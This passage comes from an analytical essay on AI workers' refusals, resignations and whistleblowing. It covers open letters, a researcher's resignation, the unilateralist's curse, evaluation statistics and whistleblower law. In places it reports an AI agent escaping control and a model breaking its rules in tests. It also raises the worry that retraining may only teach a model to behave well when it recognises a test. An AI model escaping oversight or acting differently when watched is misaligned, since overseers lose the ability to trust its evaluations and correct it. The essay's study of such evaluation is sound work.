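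Google's withdrawal from Project Maven didn't stop the project. Palantir and Anduril, two defence technology companies, were among those working on it by 2019. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of the project, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025, after nearly seven years, and a year later it was negotiating the military deal over which Turner resigned.

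The protesters changed Google's conduct for several years but had no visible effect on whether the military got its software. The protest may have delayed the software, if Google's engineers would have built a better system sooner, but nobody has published evidence either way. Google could also afford to give in. Its annual revenue was over $100 billion, and it told staff that the contract was worth about $9 million. However, leaked emails showed that its sales staff hoped such work would bring in up to $250 million a year.

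### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In 2026, staff from rival companies tried to influence the whole industry. On 28 July, 1,134 of them published a joint statement, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories had reached 1,171 in an early copy of the statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the software developer Simon Willison reported 1,324 a few days later.

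The open letter's signatories, who included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control them. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development. OpenAI backed this aim as a company. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that the world might need to slow AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to help develop the tools.

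None of the signatories promised to stop working. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. The signatories at Anthropic were hardly opposing their employer. The company had argued in June that the world lacked the tools to pace this acceleration, and its chief executive also signed.

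John Schulman, a former OpenAI researcher who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a better reason for signing. He thought the statement would help create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. An executive who wants to slow down can now point to senior people at rival companies who have publicly said they may need to do the same.

The results so far fall well short of the request. In September the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and leading companies signed its voluntary accord. In a November essay, Amodei welcomed the hotline and was still outlining what a federal law might contain. A hotline can alert a government to an incident, but it can't measure or limit how fast companies in several countries are advancing.

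### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation on X on the evening of 8 September 2026, US time. He had done pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years, only four months of it at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that AI developers sincerely thought their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. He said staff at Anthropic understood the risks but thought they had to build the technology before others did because nobody else would be responsible.

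He also attacked the replaceability argument. In the Turkish translation of his thread in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he asks researchers whether they should keep their heads down because it is all happening anyway, or use this moment to demand different conditions. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reported that he accepted his own departure would not slow the race. He was surely right. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes him as "one of hundreds just like him" in the industry, and four months gave him little time to become hard to replace.

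Any large effect therefore had to come through publicity. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The true number is probably lower, because X counts views and one user can account for several.

Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", in a post that Nolan quoted.

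Isaac and Conger reported in the New York Times article *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that some workers then urged top executives to pause development. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and published his essay on pacing four days after the resignation. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

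Politicians also reacted quickly. Three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate backed the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Three House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a planned recess until Congress had passed AI measures, according to TRT Haber's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisinde yapay zekaya ilişkin endişeler nedeniyle oturumların sürdürülmesi çağrısı*. President Trump said that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the country needed. China accused American executives of fearmongering.

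Ten weeks later, investors still put $81 billion into Anthropic in the largest stock market flotation on record, and the company was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

### What his resignation caused

Much of what followed Coxon's resignation would probably have happened without it. OpenAI's August pauses and Anthropic's halt to some of its tests had already happened when he resigned, and OpenAI's wider pause in late September followed another agent's escape. Altman had already talked about a "need" to slow AI at the end of July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

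It is harder to tell whether the resignation caused Amodei's essay. He attributed his change of course to faster AI progress and the Hugging Face attack. He had signed the July statement, and he borrowed its title for the essay. A chief executive under pressure from his staff has an obvious motive to give other reasons, so his explanation doesn't settle the question. But a company probably needs more than four days to agree on a plan that commits it to admitting permanent outside evaluators. The resignation may have brought the essay forward by days or weeks rather than caused it.

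Coxon more plausibly caused the reaction in Congress. The public had known about the Hugging Face attack since July, but the senators came together only after his posts. Even so, he had help that most people who resign would lack. He took advice from friends and from members of the AI safety community, who quickly spread his statements. In *Follow the Power*, a hostile commentary, amuseonx points out that the Wall Street Journal published its story about 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and that three safety advocates shared the thread within 15 minutes. Briefing a newspaper in advance is ordinary practice and doesn't make a warning false. But an engineer who resigned without such contacts, or in a quieter month, should probably expect far less attention. Mrinank Sharma's equally bleak letter in February had no comparable political effect.

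Coxon has become less sure that he did the right thing. At Stanford in November he said he might have had more impact "by staying and doing safety research", and he did not rule out going back, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He also claimed that the companies say they support slowing down, without meaning it, to prevent a "mass exodus" of staff. If he is right about their motive, fear of resignations affects what the companies say, but perhaps not what they do.

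Anthropic has reassigned more than 100 capabilities staff to safety and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. If they stay there for six months, capabilities research loses over 600 person-months of work. Outsiders can't tell whether Coxon's resignation influenced the reassignment, but if it made the reassignment even one percentage point more likely, it slowed capabilities research more that way than through the loss of his own work.

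### Refusing alone or together

When several people refuse at once, the company loses more work per person. In the invented project, one engineer's departure removes 5.1 months of work. If 30 of the 100 engineers leave together, filling their posts might take nine months because the company has to recruit so many people, and the replacements might then work at 80% because fewer experienced colleagues remain to train them. Each departure would then remove 12 months of work. Together, the 30 departures would remove about seventy times as much work as a single departure and delay the project by more than three and a half months.

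The real cases suggest that having more staff involved helps most when they credibly threaten to withhold something the company needs. More than 700 OpenAI employees restored Altman in 2023 by threatening to leave for jobs that Microsoft had offered them. Nine engineers were enough to delay work on Google's air gap.

Signatures alone have been less effective than refusals. In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees published a joint letter about the military's demands on AI companies. They wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon anyway, and Google later signed one without the limits its staff had asked for. The 4,000 signatures against Maven succeeded, but they were accompanied by resignations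 and refusals, and Google could easily give up the contract.

A group also depends less on any one member's reputation. After Coxon said he was keeping OpenAI shares he called "blood money", much of the discussion turned to his character, though he later promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations. Critics would have found it harder to shift the discussion to the characters of thirty people.

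Engineers don't want to be the first to refuse, but they can get around this with conditional pledges. Each agrees to refuse a particular task if at least 29 others do, and a lawyer they all trust keeps the names secret until 30 have pledged. Staff who monitor live systems should stay out of such a pledge, because users would suffer if they stopped work. A group can be wrong as easily as one person and does more damage when it is, so the pledge should state what evidence would lead its members to resume work.

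### What evidence would settle it

Companies already hold most of the evidence on how easily technical staff can be replaced. They know how long each post stood empty, how soon the replacement became productive, and whether the project missed its deadlines. The most useful records concern people who left for reasons unrelated to the project, such as a partner's new job, because a project that someone quits in protest may already have been in trouble, and the delay could easily be blamed on the resignation. If most posts were filled within weeks and projects still met their deadlines, an ordinary engineer who quietly refused would have to justify it mainly as a matter of conscience.

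The effect of publicity is harder to study because people remember the resignations that became famous. An independent body such as AIWI could keep a register of all the refusals it can verify, recording each person's role and reason, whether they went public, and what the company did over the next six months. Researchers could then compare those projects with similar ones where nobody refused. A few dozen cases wouldn't give a precise estimate, but they would show whether Coxon's experience was typical.

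Dated documents would help with individual cases. An August draft of Amodei's essay would show that he had decided before Coxon resigned, while minutes showing that the board discussed the risk of losing staff would support Coxon's account. The evaluator's company could record how long her manager took to find someone else to sign, and whether that person read the logs.

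## Whose judgement of danger should decide

The colleague who signs the safety report in the evaluator's place may have read her logs carefully and concluded that the model is safe enough to sell. At least one of them is wrong, though both may be honest and competent. If one person can decide alone, the result depends heavily on which of them it is.

### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg studied cases in which any one of several people can do something that affects everyone. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, so the others' caution doesn't keep it secret. The unilateralist's curse is that when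 any one of many well-meaning people can act on their own estimate of the benefits, they take the action more often than they should, because the person who most overestimates the benefits decides for everyone.

In the model, the act has a true value, which is positive if it does more good than harm, but nobody knows this value. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and she acts if her estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One person acts wrongly if her error is more than +1, which happens 16% of the time. With five people, the probability that all hold back is 0.841⁵, or 42%, so at least one acts 58% of the time. With twenty people, at least one acts 97% of the time.

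The act goes ahead too often in this model only because one person in favour is enough. Nobody is selfish or inclined to overrate the act. Auctions have a similar problem called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

Real colleagues read the same reports and trust the same experts, so their errors partly coincide. It is easy to extend the model to allow for this. The table shows how often an act with a true value of −1 goes ahead if the errors are independent, if half of their variance comes from a common source, or if everyone makes the same error:

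| Who can approve the act | Independent errors | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| Any one of twenty | 97% | 65% | 16% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 11% | 16% |

Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, since twenty people who all make the same mistakes are no more likely than one person to act wrongly. But shared errors also make voting less useful, because a majority can correct one person's error only if most of the others haven't made it.

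### When everyone must consent

The curse also works in reverse, when any one person can block an act. Suppose five people must all consent to an act with a true value of +1. If each wrongly objects 16% of the time, the group blocks the act 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the others think would do good.

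A veto is nevertheless very good at stopping harmful acts. If the true value is −1, all five people consent only about once in 10,000 cases. A majority vote would let the harmful act through 3% of the time and block the good one just as often. Giving everyone a veto therefore makes sense when wrongly going ahead would be far worse than wrongly stopping.

When an employee refuses to work on an AI system she believes is unsafe, her power over the project depends on whether someone else can do the task. If someone else can, she withdraws only her own work, so the most worried person on the team can't stop the project and the unilateralist's curse hardly applies. If the company specifically needs her signature, her refusal is a veto. She could then block a safe release by mistake, though a veto that lasts only until a panel meets in two days does little harm.

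Publishing a secret is closer to the HIV case, because one person can do it alone and it can't be reversed. If a dozen people have seen the evaluator's transcripts and publishing them has a true value of −1, at least one of the dozen publishes 87% of the time. A confidential report to a regulator carries less of this risk, since the regulator can investigate and decide that the employee was wrong. Interference is at least as exposed to the curse as publication, which is one reason to allow it only in an emergency.

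The curse can also affect companies. If five developers could each release a model that would do more harm than good, the least worried of them is likely to release it. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, thinks that large technology companies should take the curse into account before they introduce a product to many people at once. An executive who tells an employee not to act on her own judgement should therefore ask whether other developers have held back a similar model, and why.

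### The submarine B-59

The best-known story about a single veto comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962, US warships near Cuba dropped practice depth charges around the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war had begun and wanted to fire the torpedo, but needed the consent of two other officers. One of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. When the story became widely known in 2002, Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", as Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* reported.

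The evidence for a veto is weak. Much of the story comes from Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team on board. In *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, he recalls that the explosions went on for about four hours while the temperature in the compartments reached 45–50°C and men fainted from the bad air. By his account, Savitsky could not reach Moscow and ordered an officer to get the nuclear torpedo ready. Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov describes a conversation but no vote, and doesn't say that anyone refused consent.

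Whether Savitsky gave the order is also disputed. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that the other submarine commanders did not believe he would have given it. Arkhipov's only public account, *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1997), leaves out his own part in the decision. Arkhipov says that after the submarine surfaced, a plane blinded the men on the bridge with its searchlights just before opening fire, so Savitsky could not give any orders. Once Savitsky could see again, it became clear that the plane was firing past the submarine.

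Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, gave a different version in a 2012 interview summarised by the National Security Archive (2022). He said that when the planes came over, Savitsky panicked and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Arkhipov was still on the conning tower and saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer. But Ketov wasn't on board, and the torpedo officer, Anatoly Leonenko, gave a different account, which Peace News takes from Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*. He said Savitsky got down to the control room and gave the order, and Arkhipov shouted to him to stop.

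The rule that three officers had to agree is also uncertain. Peace News presents it as fact but gives no source. The National Security Archive (2012) reported that the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack holed the hull, which suggests that a captain could decide for himself. But Burr and Blanton report that on a sister submarine, B-130, the officer responsible for the weapon told his captain that they couldn't arm it without permission from headquarters.

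The danger may still have been real. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that unreliable communications and failing equipment might more than once have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons.

A three-person veto would have suited the situation, because surfacing by mistake would have been embarrassing, whereas firing by mistake could have started a nuclear war. If each of three officers wrongly consented 16% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would wrongly consent about once in 250 times. But these officers had spent hours in the same heat and bad air and had no news from Moscow, so they could easily have made the same mistake. In Ketov's version, Arkhipov could correct the captain because he stood where he could see the American signals. If Ketov is right, whether one officer had better evidence mattered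 more than how many had a veto.

### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". Someone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. The same goes for someone who could block an act alone. They suggest three ways to follow this principle.

People can first share their evidence and reasoning, but this takes time, and they may not know who else could act. Sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous act, as with the HIV strain. People may also still disagree after hearing everything.

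The second way is for each person to allow for the curse in her own estimate. Her choice only matters if nobody else acts, so she should ask what it would mean if everyone else had held back. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high her estimate should be before she acts, assuming the true values of such acts also follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. Four people who use it take an act with a true value of −1 only 9% of the time, compared with 50% if they act on any positive estimate. They still take an act with a true value of +1 94% of the time.

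Most people can't do this calculation in their heads, and the online post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* describes a further complication. Suppose five people are deciding separately whether to publish a risky paper that is equally likely to be good or harmful. Each person's impression of it is right three times out of four. One of them thinks the paper is good. If the other four are silent because they think it is harmful, the chance that it is good is only 1 in 28, so she should keep quiet too. But the others may have reasoned the same way, in which case she can't learn anything about the paper from their silence.

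The post's solution is for each person who likes the paper to publish it only some of the time, about 15% in a group of 15. By the post's formulas, the group would still publish a harmful paper 43% of the time and fail to publish a good one 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time. People who can talk to each other should therefore usually vote, even if they are good at allowing for the curse on their own.

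The third way is to defer to the group about what to do while keeping one's own opinion. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". A person can defer to existing laws and customs or to a majority vote. If a vote isn't possible, she can imagine how one would go and follow the result. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines in February 1975. The nuclear regulator's procedure for differing professional opinions pools judgement in a similar way inside an organisation.

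Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among people able to do something may be skewed, because others could have learned how but chose not to, thinking it was a bad idea. AI companies are an example. Many people who think nobody should build superintelligence have never applied to work on it, and a few, like Jacob Coxon, have left. A vote of the remaining staff would make building it look safer than a vote of everyone who understands the subject. Bostrom and colleagues also mention the case for including everyone the act would affect, but they don't settle who should vote.

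### Reasons not to defer

People who defer to others in what they believe, and not only in what they do, can spread a mistake. A commenter on the essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagined a population in which 90% took their opinion on some topic from a single guru. The majority view would then be one person's opinion. If the other 10% followed many different teachers and all thought the guru was wrong, their agreement would be better evidence. A company can guard against this by asking its reviewers to write down their conclusions before they discuss the case or hear what the chief executive thinks.

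A company also selects and pays its staff, so they may all err in the same direction. Armstrong describes researchers who gave flu viruses new abilities and defended the work by citing internal reviews and reviewers with priorities close to their own. He thinks such reviews work for ordinary research problems but sees no reason to trust them to judge a small chance of disaster.

In the model, adding voters does not correct a bias they all share. Suppose the staff own stock in the company, and this raises everyone's estimate of a release's value by 1. A release with a true value of −1 then looks neutral on average, so each voter approves it half the time, and a majority vote is wrong half the time however many people take part. If each of five reviewers has a veto, the release goes ahead only 3% of the time, provided that the rest of their errors are independent. So when colleagues have a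 financial interest in the launch, a company needs some outside reviewers, or a few insiders who can stop the release until somebody answers their objections.

Some unilateral acts have also done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. If he had imagined a vote among everyone with access to the documents, he would probably have concluded that he shouldn't leak them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds other examples, including Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. It argues that prison, lawsuits and lost promotions already discourage people from acting alone, and that a principle of conformity would discourage them further.

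Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that the vote might have favoured Ellsberg if it had included outsiders. A commenter on the essay makes the stronger point that many of Ellsberg's colleagues had taken part in what the papers revealed. They therefore had reasons to stay silent that had nothing to do with the common good, so the model doesn't describe them.

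Some unilateral decisions have also turned out badly. In 1859 Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia for hunting, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. People usually remember Joseph Rotblat for leaving the Manhattan Project, but he had earlier decided on his own to share the idea of an atomic bomb. In 1939 he realised that uranium could produce an enormously powerful explosion and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out he told colleagues, and according to Bostrom et al. this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the threat from Germany.

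A list of famous cases can't show whether people act alone too often. Armstrong's more practical test is whether someone else will catch the mistake. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials will look for those side effects. Armstrong thinks the unilateralist's curse matters most when there is a small chance of disaster, the activity is badly regulated or the technology is new, and he thinks all three apply to future AI.

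By this test, an employee can report a danger to a competent regulator on fairly modest evidence. She needs to be much surer before she publishes something that nobody can take back. A company about to release a model to millions of people should also be very sure that it is safe, since customers may be the ones who discover a mistake.

### What six breaches in 200 runs can show

The evaluator should apply the same caution to her own result. The 95% interval for her breach rate is 1.4% to 6.4%, calculated with the Wilson method, a standard formula for small counts. She can therefore be fairly confident that the model breaks its rules in at least 1% of runs under her test conditions.

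This interval assumes that the 200 runs were independent. If she actually ran 20 different tasks ten times each, and all six breaches came from the same task, she has found one task out of 20 that produced breaches, and the interval for the share of such tasks is about 1% to 24%. The original interval also assumes that she classified every run correctly. She can be 95% confident that fewer than ten of the 194 clean runs contain a breach she missed if a colleague rereads 50 of them and finds nothing wrong.

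Even if she knew the exact rate, she would not know how serious the breaches are or how often customers will give the model tasks like hers.

More runs are probably the least useful thing she could ask for. The top of her interval is four to five times the bottom, but unblocked breaches would be forty times as common with safeguards that caught 60% of breaches as with safeguards that caught 99%. She should therefore first ask for the replays with the safeguards on.

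Next she should find out how severe the breaches are. Three colleagues can read the six transcripts separately and write down the worst outcome each breach could plausibly have caused for a customer. They should include at least one person with no stake in the launch and one who expects the model to be safe. They shouldn't see her ratings or each other's until they have finished. If all three describe a serious harm, she has much better evidence than if they had simply agreed with her description in a meeting.

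After that, she should run a sample of real customer tasks with the tools customers use. That could change her estimate more than any number of repeats.

She should also separate what she knows better than her colleagues from what she doesn't. She ran the tests and they didn't, so she has little reason to give up her account of what the model did just because they doubt it. But she has no such advantage in judging how a hospital would cope with a deleted file. If everyone who has read the transcripts thinks the harm would be small, she should take that seriously and ask a hospital how it would be affected.

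### The disagreement over OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over a failure much like the one the evaluator found, but people who know such models well still disagree about what to do with them. Some of the OpenAI and Anthropic employees who warned Axios about unreleased models thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

Both groups could accept the same failure rate and still disagree about whether retraining would remove the behaviour or only teach the model to avoid it during tests. Outside evaluators could investigate this by writing new tasks before OpenAI retrained the model and keeping them from the training team. Each group would write down which results would change its mind. If the retrained model then completed 1,000 independent runs without a breach, the evaluators could say with 95% confidence that the breach rate under those conditions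 was below 0.3%.

A model that recognises a test might still pass it, so the evaluators would also need records of ordinary work inside the company. If breaches disappeared from the tests but continued in daily use, the people who want to stop training would have the better case. If breaches became equally rare in both, the view that the problem can be fixed would be easier to defend, though its supporters should keep checking as the model receives longer tasks and more tools.

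Even then, the two groups might disagree about whether 0.3% is low enough. More testing can't settle that, and the companies' employees have no special right to settle it for everyone else, since most of the people a breach could harm don't work there.

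## What the law protects and what objectors risk

The evaluator could be right about the six breaches and still lose her job for reporting them. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason or none unless a statute or court ruling forbids that reason. She is therefore protected only if a statute or ruling covers what she did. Lawmakers have written many such protections for disclosure, few for refusal and hardly any for interference.

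### Disclosure under California's SB 53

OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so many of their staff depend on California law. SB 53, a California act that regulates the most powerful AI models and includes protections for whistleblowers, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, found only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI. Newer models have probably brought in others.

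Any employee may report something she has reasonable cause to believe breaks the law, including SB 53. For example, she can report that a large developer published a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or ignored its own safety framework. She can also report that a developer failed to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days.

Only some employees have legal protection if they warn of a danger that doesn't involve breaking the law. The definition that FindLaw reproduces covers those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this could include everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team, and that courts may have to decide. A pretraining engineer who noticed the same danger by chance might have no protection.

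The danger must also be catastrophic, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not count, and that hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not either.

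Employees can take these warnings to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. SB 53 does not protect them if they go to a journalist. Safety staff who act in good faith can also use the anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone who reports an honest hunch has used the channel properly, but she may have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies her and punishes her.

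An employee who sues must show that her report probably contributed to what the company did to her. According to the act's text on FindLaw, the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and in deciding whether to do so, it must consider how retaliation might frighten other employees. It can also award legal fees to an employee who wins.

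Commentators disagree about what else she could recover. Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* criticizes the act for providing neither compensatory damages nor a proper time limit for suing, whereas LawAI expects damages to be available. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which is very little for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

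Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors as well. The state Assembly amended the bill on 5 September 2025, according to a summary by the California Legislature, a few weeks before the governor signed it. The late changes included removing protections for contractors and cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to another analysis by the Legislature. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, for the San Francisco Public Press, that the final text also dropped the outside auditors who would have checked whether companies followed their safety plans. The bill's sponsor later said he could not recall key details of the last-minute changes.

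California law now protects safety teams who warn the state about dangers that break no law, so "illusion" is too harsh a word for what they got. The word is fair for contractors, including outside testers, who may see a failure before any employee does. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggests that a good lawyer could argue that the act covers some of them, but a tester should not have to find out in court.

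### The European Union and Britain

The European Union protects many more people, but usually only when the report concerns a breach of law. Since 2 August 2026, its Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees and job applicants, and it also covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. The person reporting must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true.

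Whistleblowers can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. The European Commission's AI Office takes reports of breaches by developers of general-purpose models, and it opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Whistleblowers may go to the press if the authority fails to act in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. If an employer then punishes them, the court presumes that the report was the reason unless the employer proves otherwise.

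The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. An evaluator could argue that her company breaks this duty if it releases a model without measuring its safeguards. But the duty is broad, and courts have had little time to define it. Each member state applies the directive through its own employment law, so an employee in San Francisco probably can't rely on the directive just because her company has European customers.

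In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 allows a worker to report a danger even if nobody has broken the law. She must reasonably believe that her information shows a likely danger to "the health or safety of any individual" and that reporting it is in the public interest. The act covers agency staff and many contractors, but not people genuinely in business for themselves. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so many of its staff can use this law.

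Tribunals have read "likely" as more probable than not. A widely used product can meet this standard even if the risk at each customer is small. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of injuring someone at each of 10,000 customers, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one injury is 63%. One injured person is enough in Britain, whereas SB 53 requires a risk that a single incident will injure more than 50.

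British workers can report to their employer, a lawyer or a regulator on an official list. Britain has no single AI regulator, so they may have to work out which body covers the harm they expect. They can go to the press only under stricter conditions, for instance if they have already told their employer and going public is reasonable in the circumstances. If a company dismisses an employee for a protected report, she can claim compensation without an upper limit, however short her service. She can also ask a tribunal, within seven days of the dismissal, to keep her contract in force until the hearing. Any part of an agreement that would prevent a protected report is void.

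### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York's general whistleblower statute also suits warnings about AI better than SB 53 does. It covers employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a practice that they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", or who refuse to take part in it. They may report to a supervisor or a public body, but must normally try to tell the employer before going to a public body. If the employer retaliates, they can win reinstatement, lost pay and, where the retaliation was wilful or malicious, punitive damages. The state's RAISE Act, which regulates the largest AI models from 1 January 2027, will add new duties, and employees will be able to report breaches of them in the same way.

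Since January 2025, an amended Illinois statute has protected reports of a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public, as long as the person reporting believes in good faith that the danger exists. It protects refusal only when the employee believes the work would break the law.

Connecticut, by contrast, bars private employers from disciplining staff for speech that the federal or state constitution protects, unless the speech substantially interferes with their work or working relationships. In 2015 the state's Supreme Court ruled in the case of Richard Trusz, a manager at a UBS property business who said the company had dismissed him for complaining about errors in its valuations. The court held that the statute can protect what people say as part of their job if it concerns serious wrongdoing or a threat to health and safety. This matters to evaluators because their job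 is to report on models.

The Illinois and Connecticut laws will directly protect few people who build frontier models, because few of them work in those states. But Illinois and New York already apply the "substantial and specific" standard to every industry, which makes it harder to argue that AI companies could not operate under it.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

There is no federal whistleblower statute for the AI industry. Nuclear and airline safety workers have their own statutes, as Whistleblower Network News' *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill* points out, but AI staff have to rely on laws about particular kinds of wrongdoing. Anthropic's employees gained the protection of one such law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, when the company sold shares to the public in November 2026. The Act protects people at listed companies who report what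 they reasonably believe is fraud on shareholders. It would protect someone who reported that the company had misled investors about a model's safety, but not someone who reported a danger the company had disclosed.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties, and the Senate referred it to its committee on health, education, labour and pensions (U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025)). The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of federal law related to AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

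Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with the attack on Hugging Face. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen the attack and warned a government body, it is unclear whether current law would have protected her, but she would have had a good claim under the bill.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after she told the Washington Post that staff shortages were making parks and parkways less safe. In her case, a federal appeals court said that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. She won her job back in 2011. A disclosure based on a general fear that AI will end badly would probably fail this test, but one that described a failure someone had measured, and whom it could plausibly harm, could pass.

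The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, and managers or colleagues with power to deal with the problem. Unlike the law that protected Chambers, it wouldn't cover reports to a newspaper. A worker whose employer retaliated would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

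She could generally sue within six years, but the bill's procedure for complaints to the department comes from the aviation statute, which allows only 90 days. Someone who waited to see whether the company would reconsider could miss the 90-day deadline.

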